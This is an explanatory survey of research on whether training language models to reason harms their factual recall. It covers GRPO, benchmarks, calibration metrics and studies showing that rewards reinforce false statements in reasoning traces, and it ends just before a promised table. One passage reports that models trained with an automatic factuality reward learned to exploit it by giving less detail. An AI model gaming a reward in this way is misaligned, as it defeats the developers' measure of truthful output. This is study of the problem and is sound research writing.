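# Whether training language models to reason erodes their factual recall, and whether ideas from memory consolidation can prevent it

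## How reasoning models are trained and how their factual memory is tested

A large language model picks up most of its facts during pretraining, when it learns to predict text from web pages and books. Developers then train it further to reason step by step, mainly on mathematics and code. Researchers disagree about whether this further training makes the model worse at recalling those facts. They also disagree about whether remedies modelled on memory consolidation, the process by which brains stabilise new memories, can prevent any loss. In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) found growing evidence that reasoning models state more falsehoods, but no agreement on whether this holds for models that have gone through the full training sequence.

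The concern dates to a small 1989 experiment in which McCloskey and Cohen taught a neural network the 17 single-digit sums that include a one and, once it got them all right, the 17 that include a two. Correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of the new ones, to 1% after five more rounds, and to zero by the fifteenth. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference; it is also known as catastrophic forgetting. In *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, French (1999) traced the problem to the feature that makes such networks useful. They store everything in one shared set of weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network), so new learning changes weights that old learning depends on. However, the arithmetic result does not carry over directly to language models. French also described work in which the interference disappeared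 when a network had first trained on a random sample of highly structured material, which is roughly what pretraining supplies.

### From pretraining to reasoning

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each actual next token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model learns facts from the text, without anyone entering them individually. *NanoKnow* (2026), a study of small models with known pretraining data, found that the models answered more accurately when the data contained the answer, and that larger models recalled more. Pretraining produces a base model, and all later training is called post-training.

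Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers word by word. For reasoning, the examples include a reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes before its final answer. Good traces are hard for people to write, so developers often collect them from a stronger model and train a weaker one to imitate them, which is called distillation. The weaker model then learns to reproduce the stronger model's factual statements and its habits of hedging or not hedging, as well as its method.

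In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates its own attempts instead of learning from example answers. A program checks each final answer, by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against test cases, and the model gets a reward if the answer passes. Either kind of post-training can update all the model's weights or only a small added set, as in LoRA.

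### One step of GRPO

DeepSeek introduced a widely used algorithm for such training, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Take a single mathematics question. In the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model wrote 16 complete responses to it, each with a trace and a final answer. A checker gives a response 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (DeepSeek added a reward for correct formatting, which can be left aside here.) The algorithm then turns each reward rᵢ into an advantage, its standing relative to the group:

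Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the right responses and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones. If only one response were right, its advantage would be +3.87. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the question doesn't push any token's probability up or down.

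In full, GRPO maximises the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β · KL(current model ‖ reference model)

Here ρᵢ is the probability of the response under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. Clipping this ratio removes the incentive to push a response much further in one step. The last term penalises KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

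KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

Suppose a model used to name the right capital of a country with probability 0.9 and one wrong city with probability 0.1, and these probabilities are now 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.31, using natural logarithms. It would be zero if the probabilities had not changed.

The penalty gives old knowledge only limited protection. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run. This slows the drift away from the pretrained model but doesn't limit how far it can go. The penalty also covers only responses to the training questions. If those questions are about algebra, a change in what the model would say about a painter doesn't increase the penalty.

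Because the advantage applies to the whole response, training also makes false statements more likely when they appear in a trace that happens to end in the right number. Under this reward, abstention (declining to answer) earns the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know".

### Three recipes

Developers combine these stages in different ways, and *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts released reasoning models by the combination used to train them.

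Flagship models are most commonly trained with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. A small first round of SFT on reasoning traces gives the model a readable format, and RLVR then improves its success rate. DeepSeek-R1 went through this cycle twice. After SFT on thousands of examples and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, it had a second round of SFT on about 800,000 samples, some of them unrelated to reasoning, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A final reinforcement learning stage mixed reasoning tasks with general requests, and a trained reward model scored the responses to the general requests. Qwen3-32B and GLM-4-Z1-32B were also trained with SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

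The RL-only recipe applies reinforcement learning to a model that has had no SFT on reasoning traces. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known example, and others are DeepMath-Zero and DAPO-Qwen-32B, both built on Qwen2.5 models. SFT-only models are trained to imitate reasoning traces and get no reinforcement learning afterward. They include the smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

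A before-and-after comparison also requires the model from before reasoning training, and the evidence is often weaker than it looks because a different baseline was used. Yao and colleagues lacked the resources to run DeepSeek-V3-Base, so they compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same base that had already had its own post-training. They compared Qwen3-32B with itself, with the reasoning mode switched off. That comparison shows what a reasoning trace adds when the model answers, but gives little evidence of what training did to the weights. They compared only one of their four SFT-then-RL models, GLM-4-Z1-32B, with its base model.

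### Asking without the book

Factual recall means giving a correct fact from a model's weights, without documents or search. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, called this task closed-book question answering. They used existing question sets and withheld the accompanying documents.

Two of those sets remain in use. Redfield, Epstein and colleagues (2019) built *Natural Questions* from real, anonymised Google queries, and annotators marked the answers in Wikipedia pages. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) assembled *TriviaQA* from 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts. Both began as tests of reading comprehension, and their original grading rule, which requires a reply to match the listed answer, works poorly for free-form replies. When Roberts and colleagues inspected 150 replies marked wrong on Natural Questions,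 only 62% were clear errors. The rest were worded differently from the listed answer, were correct but missing from the answer list, or responded to questions that nobody could answer without more context. Researchers now usually have another language model judge whether a reply means the same as the reference answer.

SimpleQA, introduced by Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, is a harder test. It has 4,326 short questions with one undisputed answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Annotators kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models got it wrong and a second annotator independently reached the same answer. Wei and colleagues estimated the benchmark's remaining error rate at about 3%. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found further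 flaws, including 119 near-identical questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities, and cut the set to 1,000 cleaner questions. Models with search get nearly all of these right, so the test measures memory only when the tools are off.

No single question set suits every model. TriviaQA and Natural Questions have long been too easy to distinguish between strong models, while small models answer few SimpleQA questions correctly. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) measured Llama-3.1-8B at 63.5% on TriviaQA, 30.2% on Natural Questions and 5.4% on SimpleQA before any further training. Because a score of 5% has little room to fall, an unchanged SimpleQA score is weak evidence that such a model's memory is intact. Scores also depend on the instructions. Yang and colleagues made their models answer immediately, whereas Yao and colleagues let reasoning models write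 a trace first, so the latter scores reflect both the facts stored in the weights and the help the trace gives in recalling them.

### Counting right, wrong and unanswered

SimpleQA grades replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The third category makes it possible to distinguish a change in knowledge from a change in willingness to answer. For example, a model might answer 400 of 1,000 questions, 170 correctly and 230 incorrectly, and not attempt the other 600. If training only makes it stop abstaining, and it guesses 60 of those 600 correctly, its correct answers rise from 170 to 230, which looks like better recall, but its incorrect answers rise from 230 to 770.

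Real models differ by margins of this size. The percentages in the table's first two rows come from Wei and colleagues, and those in the last two come from Haas and colleagues. The wrong-answer percentages in the last two rows are calculated from the share of questions attempted.

| Model | Question set | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SimpleQA | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
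| GPT-4o | SimpleQA | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | SimpleQA Verified | 17.3 | 23.1 | 59.6 | 24.6 |
| o4-mini | SimpleQA Verified | 23.0 | 73.5 | 3.5 | 23.4 |

o4-mini's share of correct answers was 5.7 percentage points higher than GPT-5 Mini's, and its share of wrong answers was 50.4 points higher, yet the two are almost level on the F-score, the usual summary measure. Although these are different models rather than one model before and after training, they show that similar F-scores can hide a large difference in wrong answers. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the share correct among all questions and the share correct among those attempted, or 2c/(2c + 2i + n) for c correct, i incorrect and n unattempted. Wei and colleagues pointed out that a guess with a better than even chance of being right always raises the expected score. The formula also rewards less likely guesses,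 because one more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 24% therefore gains from any guess with a better than 12% chance. Wei and colleagues suggested subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer instead. With a penalty of one point, the score of the imaginary model above falls from −60 to −540.

Many reports give only the percentage of questions answered correctly. DeepSeek reports that R1 scored 17.8% on SimpleQA after the first SFT round, 28.2% after the first reinforcement learning stage, 24.9% after the second SFT round, and 30.1% at the end. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is unlikely to have taught the model enough obscure facts to explain the ten-point rise. It probably changed how readily the model answered or how well it recalled facts it had already stored, but we can't tell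 which without the counts of wrong and unattempted answers. Even when all three totals stay level, a model may have lost some facts and gained others, so some researchers track each question through training.

### Sampling and confidence

A single answer can miss a fact that the model would recall in another sample. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a fact that appears in 2% of samples has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@128 of about 92%. Yang and colleagues measured pass@k from k = 1 to k = 256 to see whether a model can still produce answers that it fails to give first. A high pass@k shows that the model can produce a correct answer, but not that it can tell that answer from the wrong ones.

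Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Confidence itself can be measured in two ways: Wei and colleagues asked models to state a percentage, and separately put the same question 100 times and took the frequency of the commonest answer. The models they tested consistently overstated their confidence. To put a number on such a mismatch, researchers often use the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts N answers into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each:

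ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m. The Brier score works answer by answer, with pᵢ for the confidence and yᵢ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%, and gets three right in each group. The first bin is off by 0.3 and the second by 0, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. The squared errors add up to 1.65 in the first group and 1.20 in the second, for a Brier score of 0.285. If the model instead claims 60% confidence on all ten, its ECE drops to zero, but its confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain because it is the same for every question. The Brier score falls only to 0.24. A model with 100% confidence in its six right answers and 0% in its four wrong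 ones would score zero on both.

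## The case that training for reasoning damages factual recall

Reasoning training doesn't reward a model for recalling who painted a picture or when a treaty took effect, but it changes the same weights that store such facts. Researchers who think this damages recall mostly write about hallucination, meaning a false statement that a model presents as true. Some compare models before and after reasoning training, and others argue that rewarding the final answer also teaches models falsehoods.

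### Gains and losses by recipe

Developers' reports conflicted. DeepSeek reported that R1 improved on SimpleQA, while OpenAI found that o3 hallucinated more than the earlier o1. To find out why, Yao and colleagues tested twelve released reasoning models, trained mainly on mathematics, logic and code, on SimpleQA and 17,944 TriviaQA questions. They tested the closest available non-reasoning version of each model on the same questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after reasoning training.

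| Recipe | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT then RL | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| SFT then RL | Qwen3-32B | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| SFT then RL | GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| SFT then RL | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| RL only | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
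| RL only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| SFT only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| SFT only | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| SFT only | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| SFT only | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| SFT only | Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

The RL-only models did worst. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero answered only a third as many TriviaQA questions correctly as its base model, and DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points. The average of the two scores fell for all five SFT-only models, by 0.4 points for Qwen3-14B and by 9.6 for the distilled Llama-3.1-8B. Only the models trained with both stages improved on both tests. Yao and colleagues point out that developers who use only one stage mostly aim at formal reasoning and neglect to test the finished model on facts, so such losses can go unnoticed.

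The cause of this pattern is less clear. Yao and colleagues did not train the models they compared, so the recipes differ in developer, data and model size as well as in their stages. For example, the general requests in R1's later training may have helped its recall more than the order of SFT and RL did. In the SFT-then-RL group, only GLM-4-Z1-32B is compared before and after training. The Qwen3-32B row, for instance, compares one model with its reasoning mode off and on. GLM-4-Z1-32B's SimpleQA gain of 0.6 points amounts to about 26 questions.

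Example questions could also have skewed the results, because base models need them to answer in the right form. Yao and colleagues therefore gave the reasoning models the same three examples, inside the user's query. The examples may still have helped the base models more, since pretraining teaches models to continue patterns.

### Answers that go missing in the trace

A model may still store some of the facts it gets wrong after reasoning training. Yao and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to check wrong answers for two faults. In flaw repetition, a model keeps rephrasing the same mistaken idea, sometimes until it reaches its length limit. When they asked DeepMath-Zero what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about living in fear, it repeated one invented line and never gave an answer. In think-answer mismatch, the final answer contradicts the reasoning trace. A distilled Qwen model named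 Freddie Keppard as the founder of the Red Hot Peppers in its trace, then answered "Fred Hager".

Flaw repetition appeared in 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong TriviaQA answers, compared with 5.8% of GLM-4-Z1-32B's, and think-answer mismatch appeared in 4.3%, compared with 1.0%. Neither fault appeared in the non-reasoning models that were checked. DeepMath-Zero got 65.6% of the questions wrong, so the two faults affected at most 12.5% of all questions. Even if the model would have answered all of these correctly without the faults, the faults would explain only 12.5 of the 20.1 points it lost.

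Calibration also worsened for two models. Yao and colleagues sampled ten answers per TriviaQA question and used the share that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence. The expected calibration error rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero and from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B, but fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B.

They then tested whether the poorly calibrated models still contained usable internal information about their own uncertainty. They trained a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity at the last token of a question to predict whether the model will answer correctly. They report that probe accuracy fell for the RL-only and SFT-only models, and conclude that those models had partly lost this information.

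The published probe figures can't support that conclusion. Nine of the ten match the models' TriviaQA scores to the decimal. The figure for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero is 15.5%, although a classifier that always predicted "wrong" would be right about 84.5% of the time for that model. Someone most likely copied the wrong numbers into the table.

The size of the weight changes also counts against simple overwriting. Weights changed almost 300 times as much on average between GLM-4-32B-Base and GLM-4-Z1-32B as between Qwen2.5-7B and DeepMath-Zero, yet the GLM model gained accuracy while DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points. Yao and colleagues infer that the amount of change alone can't explain hallucination. But an average is a crude measure, because a small change in the wrong place could still block recall of many facts.

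For the SFT-only models, they suggest that imitation teaches the outward form of reasoning without teaching a model to search its memory. This fits the finding in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) that distillation on flawed traces alone improved reasoning nearly as much as distillation on correct ones, which suggests that models learn a pattern of behaviour from the traces but few facts. However, the study did not measure losses in recall. Distillation data may also contain facts that are new to the model, and *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) found that learning new facts can cause errors about old ones.

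### The argument from the reward

In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, Li and Ng (2025) make the stronger claim that reinforcement learning itself increases hallucination, even in a model that has had SFT first. They compared twelve models in six pairs, and the reasoning model hallucinated more in every pair. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on all three of their tests, although Yao and colleagues had found that R1 did better on both of theirs.

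The tests measure different things. SimpleQA and TriviaQA require a model to produce a fact. TruthfulQA checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and R1 gave 45.2% truthful answers to V3's 53.0%. On HalluQA, a similar test in Chinese, R1 scored 51.1% and V3 59.1%. HaluEval-QA requires a model to pick the correct one of two answers, and R1 scored 51.8% to V3's 70.6%. R1 could therefore be better at producing obscure facts but worse at rejecting plausible errors.

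Only R1 and QwQ-32B were trained with large-scale reinforcement learning (RL). The other four reasoning models were trained by supervised fine-tuning on R1's traces, so most of the pairs provide little evidence about the effects of RL. Some scores are also too low for lost knowledge to explain. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6% on HaluEval-QA, where random guessing would score 50%. Many of its responses may have contained no usable choice.

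Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval-QA questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong and found that most of the errors began with a false step in the trace. They blamed a reward that checks only the final answer and gave three theoretical reasons why such a reward would lead to hallucination.

**High-variance gradients.** A gradient is the direction and size of the update that training makes to the weights. A wrong answer earns zero and so contributes nothing. Suppose the model answers correctly with probability p, and every correct answer contributes an update of size G. Then

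mean update = pG

variance = p(1 − p)G²

Li and Ng call this variance extremely high when p is small, but that is true only relative to the mean. The variance falls from 0.25G² at p = 0.5 to about 0.01G² at p = 0.01, while the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, √((1 − p)/p), rises from 1 to about 10. On hard questions, the model therefore usually gets no signal and occasionally makes a large jump. At p = 0.01, a group of 16 responses has an 85% chance of containing no correct answer. This noise makes learning unreliable, but it doesn't explain why the errors should be false statements about the world.

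**Entropy-induced randomness.** Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers:

H = −Σ π(y) log π(y)

where π(y) is the probability of answer y. To discover a correct answer that it rarely gives, a model must keep some probability on answers it hasn't tried, and many of those are false. Li and Ng conclude that successful training needs high entropy and so risks more hallucination. This describes what exploration would require, and actual training often goes the other way. Hu and colleagues report that basic RL algorithms easily make entropy collapse, so that the model concentrates on a few answers.

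When RL gives wrong answers zero reward, a model can get stuck in a spurious local optimum. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, the gradient is also zero, so training doesn't move it away from that answer. This explains why such training fails to correct a confident error, but it doesn't explain how a model that used to know the fact became confidently wrong.

All three arguments also concern questions the model sees in training. Li and Ng don't explain why practice on one kind of question, such as algebra, would harm recall on another, such as facts about painters.

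### Rewarding true statements

Their remedy, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimisation (FSPO), checks the trace as well as the answer. A verifier compares each sentence of the trace with passages from Wikipedia and scores it 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. FSPO then adds the average score to the reward for the answer.

FSPO then adjusts the advantage sentence by sentence. In a response with an advantage of +1.73, the tokens of a contradicted sentence get −1.73 instead and become less likely. In a response with a negative advantage, the tokens of a supported sentence get a positive advantage.

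Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on about 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions that require several steps. Its score rose from 35.7% to 75.5% on the MATH-500 problem set and from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA, while its truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. It also outperformed a model they trained with plain GRPO on the same mixture, so the checks on individual sentences seem to help. The gains over the base model are harder to interpret, because a score of 48% on a two-way choice is close to chance and part of the rise may come from learning to answer in the required form.

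*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) also rewards true statements in the trace, but adds a reward for declining to answer. A correct answer earns 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. The response also earns up to 1 point for the share of its statements that a knowledge base supports, and gains or loses 1 point for its format.

KnowRL applied its training to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an SFT-only model, and tested it on 300 SimpleQA questions. Wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% of the questions, and refusals doubled from 20.3% to 40.7%. The number of correct answers was five both before and after the training. KnowRL thus taught the model to refuse more of the questions it would have got wrong, but did not recover any recall overall.

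Further runs point to the reward for refusing as the main cause of the improvement on SimpleQA. Checking the trace contributed little. The model answered 80.7% of questions wrongly with the format and factuality rewards alone, and 60.7% with the format and answer rewards, which included the point for refusing. When Ren and colleagues kept the factuality reward but penalised refusals as heavily as errors, wrong answers returned to 78.7%.

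*Learning to Reason for Factuality* found that when an automatic factuality score was used directly as the reward for long answers, models learned to exploit it, for instance by giving less detail.

### False statements inside correct answers

*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that rewards teach falsehoods. It tracks individual false statements through training. In one example, the answer to a question is Mount Everest, but the model's reasoning trace first places the mountain in Arizona and gives its height as 3,000 metres, then retracts both claims. The final answer earns the reward, which also makes the model more likely to generate the claim about Arizona.

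Atmakuru and Goyal trained six Qwen and Olmo models with GRPO on 3,609 factual questions. In one experiment, they used questions from TriviaQA and started from released models that had already been post-trained. In the other, they used questions about stories and articles from QuALITY and started from base models. They continued pretraining these models on the texts, then applied SFT before GRPO.

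For each training question that a model sometimes but not always answered correctly, they took one correct response and had GPT-4.1-mini find a false statement in its trace, checking against the story or the web. In a hand check of 200 such statements from TriviaQA, 98% were indeed false. GPT-4.1-mini then turned each statement into a multiple-choice question with the falsehood as one of four options. The memorisation score is

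m(h) = average of a(Mⱼ, h) over later checkpoints j − a(Mₚ, h)

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model. Mₚ is the last checkpoint before the training step in which the falsehood h appeared, and a is 1 if that copy picks h and 0 if it doesn't. If a is 0 and the model picks h at three of the four later checkpoints, the score is 0.75. The average score over all the falsehoods, multiplied by 100, is the rise in percentage points.

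For comparison, Atmakuru and Goyal collected falsehoods from responses to 1,000 questions that they left out of training, so no reward ever reinforced them.

| Model | QuALITY, rewarded | QuALITY, unrewarded | TriviaQA, rewarded | TriviaQA, unrewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.85 | 0.89 | 3.19 | −0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.14 | 0.24 | 3.71 | −0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.52 | 0.58 | 3.56 | 0.09 |
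| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4.44 | 0.56 | 3.77 | −0.23 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 5.11 | −0.02 | 4.24 | 0.66 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.88 | 0.55 | 5.58 | 0.14 |

Across both datasets, the models became 4.83 points more likely to pick a rewarded falsehood, but only 0.17 points more likely to pick an unrewarded one. For falsehoods from responses with wrong final answers, the change was mostly near or below zero. Because the effect changes with the reward, it is hard to attribute the rise to a general sharpening of the models' preferences.

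Backtracking helps a model recover from a mistake in mathematics, but retracting a false claim gave almost no protection against learning it. On TriviaQA, the scores for retracted and unretracted falsehoods differed by 0.08 points on average and by no more than 0.18 for any model. A hand check found 87% of the "retracted" labels and 91% of the others correct, so labeling errors could hide a small difference but not a large one.

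The effect was strongest on hard questions, probably because GRPO gives rare successes larger advantages. If only one of eight responses is correct, its advantage is about 2.65, but if seven are correct, each gets only 0.38. A falsehood in the rare success is therefore reinforced about seven times as strongly. Adding a KL penalty as strong as the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero lowered the QuALITY scores by only 0.52 points on average. A second pass through the training questions did not generally erase falsehoods learned in the first.

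The models also became less likely to reject every option. Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one of the wrong options with "None of the above" and measured how often the models chose it. After training that rewarded the falsehood, this share fell by an average of 7.23 percentage points, with the largest drop, from 41.6% to 24.0%, for Qwen3-30B-A3B on QuALITY. The share showed no consistent change for unrewarded falsehoods and rose for falsehoods from responses with wrong final answers. This suggests that the reward made the models more likely to commit to something false, although rejecting a list of options is a narrow form of abstention.

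Most of these questions had no true answer among the options, so a higher score doesn't show that a falsehood had replaced a fact. In a hand check of 200 TriviaQA items, 39 did include the true answer. On those, the models picked the true answer 27 times before training and 15 times after one pass, while the number of times they picked the falsehood rose from 8 to 14. This is the closest the study comes to showing that training damaged something the models knew, but it is based on very few questions.

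The results don't transfer directly to ordinary reasoning training, because Atmakuru and Goyal trained on factual questions rather than mathematics or code. A trace about algebra presumably contains few claims about mountains for the reward to reinforce. The mechanism matters most when developers include factual questions in RL, and Atmakuru and Goyal report that companies and academic groups do this. A model that picks a falsehood from a list also might not state it unprompted, although the models did become more likely to generate the falsehoods when asked the question.

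Overall recall improved even as the models learned falsehoods from their own traces. Over two passes of training, accuracy on the 1,000 held-out questions rose on average by 3.2 points on TriviaQA and 8.9 on QuALITY. Yang and colleagues likewise raised Llama-3.1-8B's TriviaQA score from 63.5% to 69.9% with reinforcement learning on factual questions.

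## The case that training for reasoning makes stored facts easier to reach

A language model can store a fact in its weights and still fail to state it when asked. Some researchers argue that writing a reasoning trace helps a model recall such facts, and that reinforcement learning (RL) can make it better at recalling them.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues measured the gap between what models store and what they can recall, testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four separate questions about it. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% without a reasoning trace, but only 11–12% with one.

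The looser standard for storage makes the gap between stored and known facts look larger. A model counted as storing a fact if it succeeded on either of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it answered all four questions correctly, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. Even so, in models trained to reason, the trace recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but didn't know, and at most 20% of those they hadn't stored. The difference should have been much smaller if traces mainly produced lucky guesses.

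### Switching the trace on and off

Some models have a switch that turns the reasoning trace on or off. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared the two modes in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They sampled up to 100 answers per question in each mode, using SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

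Pass@k was higher with reasoning on for every model and both question sets, and the gap often widened as k grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. Reasoning produced correct answers that many direct attempts had missed. If it only raised the probability of answers that were already likely, the gap should have narrowed as k grew.

The sampling settings may explain part of Qwen's gain. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B chose each token from the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability, but with reasoning off, the threshold was only 80%. The lower threshold excludes more of the unlikely answers that pass@k is meant to find. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash also improved with reasoning on, and its settings were the same in both modes.

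Reasoning could also help by breaking complicated questions into steps. However, 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions need only one step, and Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence that reasoning helped more on the others. There were too few multi-step questions to rule out a moderate difference.

### Extra computation

Every token a model writes before its answer gives it more computation. To test whether the extra computation helps regardless of the tokens' content, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original length. Accuracy rose from 0.206 with reasoning off to 0.262 with the filler on SimpleQA Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions.

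The model might have done better only because its training favoured reasoning mode, so Gekhman and colleagues also tried a trace with a single "Let me think." The long filler did consistently better, so the length itself helped. For example, the model gave the wrong year for Mary Engle Pennington's induction into the National Inventors Hall of Fame when it answered directly or after the single sentence, but gave the correct year, 2018, after the long filler. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew with length up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

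With its own traces, the model scored 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, over slightly fewer questions. Meaningless filler therefore accounts for roughly three quarters of the gain in single-answer accuracy on SimpleQA Verified and more than four fifths on EntityQuestions. But filler never fully matched real traces on pass@k, which suggests that the content of the traces matters too.

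### Related facts, true and false

Reasoning traces for factual questions mostly list candidate answers and related facts, and rarely contain a chain of deductions. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that these facts make the answer easier for the model to retrieve, much as thinking of one concept makes related ones easier for a person to recall. They call this factual priming.

Researchers extracted the facts from each reasoning trace, removed any that repeated the question or identified the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning off. As a control, they gave it a meaningless sentence repeated to the same length. The facts worked considerably better than the control and recovered most of the gain in pass@k from reasoning. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Flash named Jitari Malla when asked directly for the tenth king of Nepal, but correctly named Birendra when given a list of the other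 kings from its own trace.

The lists could still have revealed some answers, because the filter removed a mention of the answer only if the sentence connected it to the question. A stricter filter that removed every mention reduced the benefit, but the facts still helped clearly more than the filler.

Priming is also risky because the model may invent the related facts. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in each trace with a search-enabled model. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of traces with only true facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

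Hard questions could cause both kinds of error, so they also compared traces for the same question. They plotted accuracy after false facts against accuracy after true ones and fitted a line, whose slope would be 1 if false facts made no difference. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some accuracies came from as few as ten traces, and random error in them also flattens a fitted line. Choosing only traces with true facts would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%.

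Reasoning can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-32B's answers with and without reasoning on TriviaQA questions. Reasoning changed 10.2% of all answers from wrong to right and 6.3% from right to wrong. Yao and colleagues also found the resulting net gain of about four points for this model. Some of the changes may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently even when the setting is unchanged.

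Wang and colleagues then trained two smaller Qwen3 models with GRPO, using groups that mixed direct answers with answers given after reasoning. A reasoning trace earned less credit if the model did better without one. The method improved factual accuracy and preserved performance in mathematics.

### Practising recall

Yang and colleagues tested whether RL could improve direct recall without a reasoning trace. They used GRPO to train three instruction-tuned models on factual questions that the models had to answer immediately. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with the reference and gave a reward of 1 or 0. They also removed test questions about any fact that appeared in training, so the models couldn't improve just by learning the answers.

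The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after RL. PopQA is a set of questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure.

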